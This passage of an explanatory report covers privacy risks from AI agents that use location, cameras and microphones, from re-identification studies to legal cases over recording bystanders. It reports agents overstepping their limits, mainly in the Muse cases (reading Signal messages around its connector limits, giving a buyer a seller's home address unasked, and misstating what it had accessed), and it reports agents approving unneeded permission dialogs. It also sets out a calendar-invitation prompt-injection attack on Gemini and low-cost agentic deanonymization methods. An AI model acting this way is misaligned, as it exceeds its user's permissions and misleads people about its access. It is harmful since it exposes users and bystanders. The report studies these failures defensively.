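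Critics replied that people would be much harder to single out in a larger crowd, and one estimate was that only 1% would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of call records from 1 million people. Each record gave the hour of a call and the phone antenna used. If an observer knew three of these points about each person, the share of people who were unique fell only from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. With four points, 98% of the million were unique.

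For larger populations, the team had to rely on a model, which they used to estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They also derived a lower bound of 22% for four points and 87% for five, assuming that people's movements are independent of one another. These country-scale figures are therefore less certain than the measured ones. But the critics' method did poorly where the team could check it. Using a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30% of the million would be unique, when the true figure was about 70%. People are harder to single out in larger datasets, but the difficulty grows much too slowly with size to make a detailed trace anonymous.

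### The Strava heatmap

Publishing totals instead of individual traces leaves out each person's route, but it can still reveal where a group is if few other people in the area are recorded. Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map that was brighter wherever its users had exercised more. Fortune (2018) reported that Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed in January 2018 that the map showed activity around US military bases in war zones. The bases stood out as bright dots in parts of Syria and Afghanistan because hardly anyone there except soldiers and aid workers wore a fitness tracker, whereas in North American and European cities a soldier's run was hidden among those of thousands of civilians.

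Strava replied that the map aggregated and anonymised over a billion activities and left out those that users had marked as private, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities*. That was apparently true, but it didn't help because, as in a homogeneity attack, nearly everyone in the group shared the sensitive fact, here a connection with the base. A soldier who kept every run private would also have gained little if colleagues shared theirs.

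Wired also reported a worry that someone could use Strava's data to follow individuals. Paul Dietrich, a researcher and activist, claimed to have tracked a French soldier from an overseas deployment back home. Dietrich used other public data from Strava's website, so the totals alone did not reveal the soldier's movements, but an observer could use the map to decide where to start looking.

### Differential privacy

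Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It applies to a procedure, M, that adds randomness to its results. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In the inequality, epsilon (ε) limits how much the probability of a result may differ with and without the person's data. If epsilon is zero, the two probabilities must be equal, so the result can't depend on anybody's data. As epsilon grows, one person's data may affect the result more, and an observer may learn more about that person. Unlike k-anonymity's guarantee, this one holds whatever else the observer knows.

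Suppose a city counts 400 phones in a square at noon. It can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε to that count. The last column of the table applies the same limit to a yes-or-no question about one person, such as whether Maya was in the square.

| Epsilon | Largest allowed ratio between the probabilities | Average error in the count of 400 | Best possible reliability of an answer about Maya |
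|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.2 | 99% |

With an epsilon of 0.1, the city gets a useful count, but the answer about Maya is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics. Christin describes a sensing system in which the mobile network gives organisers a rough count of possible contributors in an area, with enough noise that they can't infer whether a particular person is there.

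For a single user's request, the same property is a defect. Someone who asks an agent for a nearby restaurant wants the answer to depend heavily on where they are, and strong differential privacy would make it almost independent of that. A weaker variant, geo-indistinguishability, only makes nearby places hard to tell apart, so the agent could suggest restaurants in the right part of town but couldn't give precise directions to them.

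Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their epsilons add up under the simplest accounting. If a phone reported its position every hour for a year at an epsilon of 0.1 each time, the total would be 876, which guarantees practically no privacy.

Differential privacy might not have hidden the bases on Strava's map either. It limits the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any published result, and for a group that limit grows with every member. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit for 100 soldiers is e^10, or about 22,000. The map could have concealed whether a particular soldier went running and still shown where the soldiers were.

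### The falling cost of finding a name

Linking a unique location trace to a name used to take skilled work, which gave people some practical protection. AI agents can now do much of that work. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave location traces to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents worked out each person's likely home and workplace, looked up the addresses, and checked a Swiss register to see how many households shared the building. They then searched directories, company websites and social media for a name, stopping if the evidence was too weak.

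The 43 participants had consented, and the researchers simulated three weeks of movements around their real home and work addresses. The agents named 19 people and were right about 18 of them. The researchers had searched manually and judged that 25 of the 43 could be identified. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. At that price, someone who bought the traces of 10,000 phones could try to name all the owners for about $22,400.

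Better technology may not explain all of the gap between the 42% success rate and Krumm's 5%, because the studies also differed in other ways. The Swiss traces were simulated, always included the home, and came from a small sample in a country with good public registers. About half the participants lived in single-household buildings, where an address is nearly enough to identify someone. The attack's low cost matters more than its success rate, because it means an attacker need not choose targets carefully.

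Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person by any available means. As identification gets easier, more of the data that brokers sell as anonymous should fall under the GDPR, including its rule on purpose limitation.

Text can also identify people, which matters for an agent that transcribes what it hears. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify them. It correctly named 67% of them, for $1 to $4 per person, and 90% of the names it gave were right. In a separate test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 only reduced the share of correct matches from 68% to 55%,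 at the same precision. Being one of many candidates therefore protects people as little here as it does with location traces.

People who link their accounts are easier to find than most. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for the participants in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic can check how many they missed, but most people in such data are probably still hard to name, especially if they have published little about themselves.

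To measure properly how often models can identify people, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models identified the person in about 48% of the interviews. Hiding the names of people, places and organisations did little to prevent this. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, 85% were still identified by at least one model after the names were hidden. Together, a job, a career change and an unusual project can be as distinctive as a home and a workplace.

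Rewriting the text more thoroughly seems to work better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), agents could identify at most seven of 53 transcripts after a language model had adaptively rewritten them for privacy. When the rewriting dealt with eight fixed attributes instead, they could identify up to 14. As with location, removing more also leaves less for anyone studying what the person said.

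### Photographs without coordinates

A photograph can reveal a person's location even if the phone removes the coordinates from it. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 500 photographs they had taken in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. On their first guess, models that reason step by step placed about 12% of the photographs within 564 metres of where they were taken, which is close enough to count as precise location under California law. That was roughly twice the rate of 268 people without special training.

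*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly showed the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken and 58% within 25 km, for about 17 cents per photograph. General scenery, such as vegetation or building density, mainly helped it find the region, and it relied on small, distinctive details to get closer.

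Those details are also the easiest to change. Shi and colleagues built a tool that edits a few of them so that the picture seems to come from a different place with similar scenery. This reduced the share of photographs placed within 1 km of where they were taken from 26% to 4%. The tool suits someone posting a holiday picture, but it is riskier for an agent that has to read a street sign or check a doorstep, because the agent may need the details that the tool would alter.

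### An agent that already knows its user

All these attacks begin with data about an unknown person. A personal agent usually has its user's identity from the start, through the account, email address and perhaps years of messages. A pseudonym can't hide the user from the agent, so protection depends on who else can see the data and whether they can link it to the user. The main places to check are the provider's logs, its training data and the material it shows to human reviewers.

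A provider can store its logs under random numbers and keep the list that links numbers to accounts separately. This protects users from a curious employee and limits the damage if only the logs leak. But if one number covers all of a user's requests, the location readings among them form a trace like the ones Thees and colleagues used. Changing the number for every task would break the trace, but it would also make a user's data harder to find and delete on request, unless the provider kept a record of the link between user and numbers that the numbers were meant to hide.

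A log of someone's requests to an agent may be enough to identify them without a name, since it resembles a search history. In 2006, AOL published search histories with numbers in place of names, and a reporter identified one of the searchers. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave an agent histories from the same release, leaving out those in which people had plainly identified themselves. The agent found identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

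Instructing a model to respect privacy doesn't keep names out of the logs either. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, the share of interviews that the models correctly identified fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its search, so a log that included the search results would contain the name.

Differential privacy is best suited to training data, because a model learns from many people and doesn't need to remember any one of them. A provider can add noise during training to limit how much any user's data affects the model, though this usually makes the model perform somewhat worse. The limit has to cover everything a user contributes. If it covers only one photograph at a time, a model could still learn what a user's kitchen looks like from hundreds of pictures of it. Models can remember individuals. In Wen and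 Li's tests, three models named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, presumably from public pages in their training data. Those tests didn't measure how often a model would reveal something from a private conversation.

Human review is the hardest case, because a reviewer checking why an agent mistook a doormat for a parcel needs to see the doorstep. Removing the account name does little if the picture shows the house number. The provider could crop the picture to the doormat and blur any faces, which would remove most of what identifies the household and keep what the reviewer needs. A transcript of a sound recording would hide the voice but not what the person said, and it would be useless if the agent had misheard a word. In that case, the provider could ask the user before showing the recording to anyone, and let the user play it back first to know exactly what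 it contains.

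## Whether limits hold when an agent oversteps or is hijacked

Cropping a picture or removing a name helps with data that an agent had a reason to collect, but some data leaves a device only because something went wrong. A smart speaker may mistake a word on television for its wake word, an agent may do more than its user asked, an attacker may take over the agent, or the software around it may have a flaw. There is evidence about all four failures, though much of it comes from tests and some doesn't involve a microphone or camera.

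### False activations

The best-known measurements of accidental listening come from smart speakers. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television from 12 series to popular speakers, twice, and recorded when a speaker activated without anyone saying its wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a sentence or two. At the highest rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would have nearly four false activations daily.

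The devices were commercial products, but the test took place in a laboratory and used television instead of a household's own conversation. The wake-word detector was the limit that failed. A mute switch would have prevented every false activation, but also every intended one. A less drastic safeguard is a second check on the device before any sound leaves it. Android phones now work this way, so the 2020 rate is weak evidence about current phones.

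It still lends some weight to Apple's warning about several assistants listening at once on Android. A mistake could also have worse consequences than in 2020, when a misheard word typically sent a short clip to a company's server, because an agent that mistakes the same clip for a request may act on it.

### Agents that answer permission dialogs

Android's permission dialog is meant to let a person decide whether an app can use a sensor. But an agent that works by screen automation can press "Allow" itself, just as it can press any other button on the screen.

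*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of how often agents approve unnecessary permission requests. The researchers gave four models 67 tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding a calendar event, in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, they inserted a permission dialog that looked like Android's own. The agent received both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, so it could read what the dialog said. Its instructions explained how to tap and type, but not how to handle permission requests.

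Each task ran four times, each time with a different permission request. When the agent was setting an alarm, the Clock app asked in one run to send notifications, which an alarm needs. In the other runs it asked for location to update time zones and show the weather, for contacts to share alarms with friends, or for the microphone so the user could stop the alarm by voice. These three features are plausible, but none is necessary for setting an alarm. The researchers held that the agent should refuse such unnecessary requests or leave them to the user, and at least two of three outside experts agreed in every case.

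Across 1,072 trials, the models allowed between 25.6% and 69.2% of the unnecessary requests. The rates for the microphone and location varied widely.

| Request | Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unnecessary requests | 26.8% | 69.2% | 25.6% | 56.1% |
| Clock: microphone, to stop alarms by voice | 14.3% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Calendar: microphone, to enter events by voice | 21.4% | 100% | 0% | 42.9% |
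| Clock: location, for time zones and weather | 13.6% | 68.2% | 57.1% | 68.2% |
| Calendar: location, to suggest venues | 50.0% | 100% | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Contacts: location, to show who is nearby | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Zoom: microphone, to speak in a meeting (necessary) | 60.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Gemini's results in Calendar and Contacts are the most worrying, because it pressed "Allow" every time. GPT-5 was more careful about the microphone in Calendar, but it also refused four of Zoom's five microphone requests, which would have prevented a user from speaking in the meeting. However, the Zoom figures come from only five tasks, and a person can join a meeting just to listen.

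The researchers also checked whether the models were judging the request itself. They wrote a deliberately odd dialog in which Calendar asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The four models together allowed the request in 6 of 41 trials when the agent was working in a music app, and in 43 of 56 trials with the same dialog when the agent was working in Calendar. The stated reason made no more sense in the second case, but the request came from the app the agent was trying to use.

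Some of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. While adding the note "classroom 101" to an event, Gemini wrote that it saw no connection with the contacts, but "in order to proceed I need to allow this request". Pressing "Don't allow" would also have closed the dialog, so allowing the request was unnecessary. The researchers treat such passages only as illustrations because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice, and the comparison between the two apps is better evidence.

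A permission dialog protects people because someone other than the program requesting access makes the decision. An agent that answers the dialog lacks that independence, because the dialog is holding up its task and it has much the same reason to press "Allow" as the app has to ask. Android then treats the permission as the user's decision, even though the user may never have seen the dialog. The permission also outlasts the task. If an agent lets Clock use the microphone while setting an alarm for tomorrow, Clock keeps that access until someone withdraws it, and the user has no particular reason to check.

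Better instructions helped, but they also had a drawback. The researchers tried adding one sentence that told the agent to check whether the task required the permission. They also tried a four-step procedure that ended in refusal unless the permission was strictly necessary.

| Model | Unnecessary requests allowed: no guidance | One sentence | Four steps | Necessary requests allowed: no guidance | One sentence | Four steps |
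|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0% | 100% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The four-step procedure stopped nearly all unnecessary access, but it also led the agents to refuse most of the access they needed, such as permission for an alarm to send notifications. The single-sentence instruction was a better compromise for Gemini and Qwen, although Gemini still allowed more than a fifth of the unnecessary requests. In a smaller test with Calendar, some combinations of model and instructions did well on both counts, but the same instructions often failed with another model.

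These results come from a test with one agent framework, five apps and dialogs that the researchers inserted. The experts' labels also can't substitute for users' own preferences, since some people would gladly let their calendar suggest a nearby venue. A commercial agent may have instructions about permissions that these agents lacked, and newer models may decide differently. The exact rates therefore matter less than how they shifted with the app and the wording, because a limit that depends on such details is unreliable.

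The researchers suggest separating the agent that does the task from whatever approves permissions, but they have not tested this. The operating system could enforce the separation by ignoring simulated taps on its own permission dialogs and leaving the decision to the user. Roesner and colleagues' 2012 prototype ignored simulated taps on the camera button in the same way. People would still approve some requests they shouldn't, as Yan's participants did, but they would at least know that an app had asked for the microphone.

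### Muse and the private messages

The most prominent examples of overreach outside the laboratory involve Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. Within days of its release, Muse sent a notification to Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., while he was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. The notification suggested that their conversation would make a good column and mentioned a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten had not asked for this and remembered refusing Muse access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

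Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. Manton Reece, who develops a Mac app, tested whether it could have. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) explains that macOS refused to let a test program open the Messages database without Full Disk Access, a permission that covers nearly all files on the computer. Trying to reach the database through another app that had this permission triggered a further prompt, which Aten would probably have noticed. Reece was fairly confident that Muse could not read the database without permission, but could not work out afterwards what had happened.

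Muse's own account did not help establish what it had accessed. Reece thinks its first claim to Aten, that it had read his notifications, was fabricated. The model generates an agent's account of what it accessed in the same way as any other text, so a user needs a record kept by the operating system to find out what the agent accessed.

Two months later, the news agency Reuters found a method that Reece had not tried. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the phone's notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots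 with Apple's accessibility tools for disabled people. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

During its initial setup, Muse had received the permissions it later used. Meta's Connector tool lets users choose which apps Muse may reach, but Muse bypassed it. The Connector was the limit that failed, because it covered only one of several routes to the same data. OpenClaw's list of allowed commands has a similar gap.

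Meta and its employees disagree about whether users had agreed to this. One employee found that Muse had access to notifications on Android by default. According to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, a Meta spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this in the settings. Even if Meta is right, users had agreed only to let Muse see notifications or operate a computer, and a person can easily do that without realising that it includes their sister's encrypted messages.

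Refusing notification access would have stopped Muse on Android, but the user would have lost every reminder based on a notification. The iPhone offered better protection in this case, regardless of what Muse tried or what the user had clicked, presumably because iOS gives an ordinary app no comparable way to read another app's messages. For the same reason, an agent on an iPhone can do less for its user.

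In early October, Apple said it would tighten Full Disk Access because so many agents were requesting it (Miller, *Apple says it’s tightening macOS privacy controls*, 2026). A test version of macOS 27.3, released in November, adds stronger warnings before users grant Full Disk Access, and permissions for individual apps (Pandey, *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, 2026). The warnings address the route that Reece tested, but not the one through screenshots. Apple is also splitting the single setting for device control and data access in two, to make it clearer what users are permitting (MacRumors, *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control*, 2026). This change may be more useful against the screenshot route.

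Other employees received messages that Muse may have made up. One was chatting with it about fishing and the tides when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts encourage Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be hallucinating in response to them. Meta says it has dealt with these cases. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

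The explanation is reassuring about the bank accounts, but the design is still a concern. The company had told the agent to make contact without being asked, so there was no request to compare its actions with. An agent with the same encouragement and access to a microphone or camera would have a reason to look for something to talk about.

This evidence doesn't show how common such incidents are. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where employees report faults, and Meta calls the incidents isolated. Employees also test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. But the evidence that Muse could access Signal doesn't depend on employees' reports, because Reuters and its partners reproduced the access.

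### Muse and the home address

In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer wrote that he had arrived, Muse answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit, according to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. The buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, gave up after 20 minutes. He had thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

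Muse did not need a sensor to get the address, because Robb had entered it himself as the pickup location. He says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. This is a harder case than the Signal messages, since the purpose of a pickup location is to tell a buyer where to go. Most sellers would share it eventually, but only after agreeing to the sale and learning who was coming and when. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient and the type of information were acceptable, but the condition for sharing it had not been met.

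Meta had safeguards meant for such situations. Muse is designed to ask for approval before more sensitive actions, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). A Meta tool called Sentinel also monitors everything that leaves the agent's virtual machine and looks for a policy that authorises it, SiliconANGLE reported. It isn't known why neither safeguard prevented the disclosure. At the end of September, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation it already had (Sood, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026). If the software treated the pickup location as information for buyers, a check on outgoing data could have worked as intended and still let the address through.

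Asking Robb once before sharing his address with someone new would have been enough. Meta's executives had worried about permission fatigue, which is a good reason to ask rarely, but sharing a home address is one of the strongest cases for asking.

The same mistake could easily happen with live location. If Muse had been able to read the location of Robb's phone, it could have truthfully told the buyer that Robb was out, which would have been worse because the buyer was a stranger who knew the address.

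### The calendar invitation

An agent that misreads its user's wishes is still trying to carry them out, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection follows someone else's instructions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an outsider could hijack Google's Gemini assistants with an email, a shared document or a meeting invitation. The victim only had to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that day, and Gemini would read the attacker's text along with everything else and follow it.

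The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Some acted only within the assistant, such as by deleting appointments or showing the user false information. Others affected the home, including one that opened the windows. In one of the two most relevant scenarios, Gemini started streaming video of the user through Zoom. In the other, it opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location.

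Turning off Gemini's own camera access would not have stopped the video stream, because Zoom already had permission to use the camera. The location attack may not have needed location permission either, since the operator of a web page can usually estimate a visitor's area from their network address.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks. Their method, borrowed from a car security standard, combines the harm an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. Ease is the average of six scores from zero to three, covering equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do.

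Suppose an attack works at any time (3) and needs only a laptop (3), a competent programmer (2), the victim's email address (2), a few days' preparation (2) and a routine question from the victim (2). These scores average 2.3, which counts as "likely". If the attack captured live video of the user, its impact would be critical and the risk very high. Finding out the user's neighbourhood or town would have only a moderate impact, but the risk would still be high. The 73% is a judgement about what attackers could do and how much harm they would cause. It doesn't measure how often they succeed or whether anyone had tried.

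Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, and by late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. They estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

This is a large improvement on paper, but it depends on the defences working most of the time. Being filmed at home is just as harmful after the fixes, so an attack with this critical impact can be rated medium on the researchers' scale only if its ease score falls below 1.2, which makes it "unlikely". A classifier can help lower that score, but it may miss an attack phrased in a new way. A confirmation is more dependable, provided that the user, not the agent, answers it and pays attention. Someone who asks about the day's appointments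 and is then asked to confirm a video call has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

Information flow control would address the cause more directly, because after reading a stranger's invitation, Gemini could not have opened Zoom without the user asking, however the invitation was worded. A lens cover would have blocked the picture but not the sound.

Google's statement undersold the techniques by calling them "theoretical", because they worked on assistants that the public was using at the time. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so the study is evidence that the attacks were possible in early 2025, not that they harmed anyone else. Google's assistants have changed since then, and the same invitations may well fail today.

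### The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

In all the earlier cases involving agents, a model made a poor decision, but a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, could expose a camera without misleading a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw in the panel that lets people use Gemini beside a web page.

Chrome gives its Gemini panel more power than an ordinary web page so that Gemini can help with complicated tasks. The panel can read files on the computer, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone. Browser extensions, which are small add-ons such as ad blockers, normally can't control the browser's own components, but many can legitimately change web pages. The panel displays Gemini's web page, and Chrome let an extension with fairly basic permissions alter that page inside the panel. The extension's code could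 then use whatever the panel could use.

In Unit 42's demonstration, an ordinary extension turned on the camera and microphone without asking for consent. It also read local files and took screenshots of other pages. The user only had to have the extension installed and click the Gemini button. Interfering with Gemini's page in a normal tab would have given the extension no special access, so the danger came from the privileges Chrome gave the Gemini panel.

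Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix 74 days later, on 5 January 2026. The public learned the details after the fix. Unit 42 described a demonstration and reported no attacks on real users. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026), from early March, warns more generally that browsers with built-in agents cross boundaries that used to separate their parts.

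The limit between extensions and the browser's own components failed. Most protections against a misbehaving agent would not have helped, because instructions to the model, classifiers for prompt injection and labels on what the model had read work only when the model is involved, and the extension could go straight to the camera. The operating system might not have shown a permission prompt either if the user had already given Chrome access for video calls. An indicator would have come on, but someone who has just opened an assistant that can listen may not find a microphone indicator suspicious.

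Chrome could have prevented the silent recording by asking the user for permission each time the panel used the camera, in a dialog that code inside the panel couldn't answer. Turning off Chrome's camera and microphone access in the operating system would also have prevented it, but video calls in the browser would then stop working too. Giving the panel less access would have limited the damage without any prompts, because an extension can't inherit access that the panel doesn't have. Gemini doesn't need the camera to summarise a recipe, for example.

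Google will vet outside companies under its certification scheme for Android, but such vetting would not have helped with the flaw or the calendar invitations, because both affected Google's own assistant on Google's own software. Gemini users would need someone other than Google to check the assistant just as strictly.

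## People who are recorded without having agreed

Stricter checks on Gemini would mainly protect the people who use it. But an assistant's microphone also picks up people near the user, who have never seen its settings or accepted its terms. The user can't consent for them.

A location reading can also reveal where people other than the phone's owner are, because people travel together. If a user shares a live position while driving a daughter to a swimming lesson, anyone who sees the position and knows about the lesson can tell where the daughter is. Messages raise the same problem, as the woman whose Signal message Muse picked up had no part in choosing her sister's settings.

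### What sensing projects did about bystanders

Participatory sensing projects could often protect bystanders by collecting less. Bystanders' conversations stay private if a project publishes only loudness figures, as in the proposed noise campaign, or obscures the sound, as Nokia did in Lausanne.

However, both projects let the person carrying the phone decide whether to record, not the family or colleagues within earshot. The Copenhagen study had a similar gap. Its phones recorded calls and text messages, and many of the people at the other end had presumably never heard of the study.

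Collecting less data works well when a project needs only a measurement, but an agent that takes notes on a conversation has to capture what people say. Some companies also want those words for their own use.

### Neon and the other half of the call

In September 2025 an app called Neon began paying people to record their phone calls, which it sold to AI companies as training data. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) gives the rates as 15 cents a minute, or double if the other person also used Neon, up to $30 a day. Within eight days, Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*

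Neon promised to record only its own user's side of a call unless both people used the app. The American Bazaar quotes a privacy lawyer who thought the aim was to avoid wiretap laws. Another lawyer suspected that Neon might record whole calls and merely cut the other person from the transcript. The files that later leaked mostly support Neon's claim. iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn’t Just Selling Your Data* reports that most contained only one side of the call, except where both people used Neon.

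A recording of only one side of a conversation can reveal a lot about the other person. Someone who tells a friend "I'm sorry the chemotherapy isn't working" reveals the friend's illness, even if the friend's voice isn't recorded.

The promise didn't cover the other person's phone number either. TechCrunch found that Neon's servers let anyone get any other user's recordings and transcripts. 9to5Mac's *Viral call recording app taken offline after exposing call recordings, transcripts, more* adds that the exposed records included the number called, the call's time and length, and what the user earned from it. So people who had never installed Neon could have their number exposed alongside a conversation about them.

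According to TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls*, the reporters also found long recordings that seemed to be of face-to-face conversations, which users had apparently made in secret to earn more money. Recording only one side of a call doesn't protect the other people in these conversations, because a phone on a table picks up everybody.

Neon's founder took the app offline without telling users about the flaw. It returned in early November after outside experts helped review its code, and by March 2026 the company had $25 million, Aiello reports. Better security makes another leak less likely, but it doesn't give the person at the other end of the call a say in whether the recording is sold.

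### Whose consent the law requires

American recording laws differ in whose consent they require. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough to record a conversation. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation or certain calls on mobile and cordless phones (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

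Suppose a user and a friend talk in the kitchen while an agent takes notes. The user's consent is enough under the federal rule, but in California the friend must agree too. If the user then goes to another room and leaves the phone recording while the friend talks to someone else, the user is no longer a party to the conversation. The recording then appears to violate even the federal rule, because nobody in the conversation has consented. This could easily happen, since people use agents to do things while they are elsewhere.

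One party's consent is also not enough under the federal rule if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or civil wrong. People suing AI companies argue that breaking California's law is such a wrong. But the federal appeals court that covers California requires the criminal or wrongful purpose to be separate from the recording itself. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers this requirement a significant hurdle in *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026).

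Another open question is whether the company behind the recorder counts as an eavesdropper. If its software is only the user's tool, like a tape recorder, the company arguably isn't listening. That is harder to argue if the company also uses the conversation to improve its products.

### Lawsuits over AI meeting recorders

A lawsuit against Otter, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them, alleges that the company recorded people without their consent. The first plaintiff had no Otter account and had only joined a Zoom meeting where the software was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*.

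In August 2026 a federal court in California let the main claims against Otter.ai, an AI note-taking service, proceed. It found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including to develop AI models, according to *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (Baird Holm, 2026). The surviving claims include wiretapping under federal and California law and a claim under an Illinois law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and held that several plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy. The ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove the remaining claims but doesn't decide whether Otter broke the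 law.

Otter's software appears in the list of participants, so people can object to it. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting such notetakers before meetings start. A competitor, Granola, captures sound directly from the user's computer, so nothing appears in the meeting. The plaintiffs who sued it in July 2026 quote its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify the others, but both are off by default.

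Even people who hear a notice may not learn enough from it. In another California case, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and heard a notice that the call would be recorded. She claims the notice didn't disclose that the voice agent belonged to a separate company, SoundHound, which would use the conversation to improve its AI.

AI companies and their customers have also won some rulings. In January 2026 a court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim over AI transcripts of calls to dental clinics, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In July another court dismissed a case about Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint, according to Bleicher and Landis.

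### Camera glasses and their recording light

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contract workers in Kenya had reviewed footage from Meta's camera glasses, including scenes of people undressing. Buyers of the glasses sued Meta in March, and their lawyers extended the case to bystanders on 31 August, according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). The lawyers argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to appear in a video has not agreed to let Meta store it and show it to workers abroad. Meta disputes the allegations.

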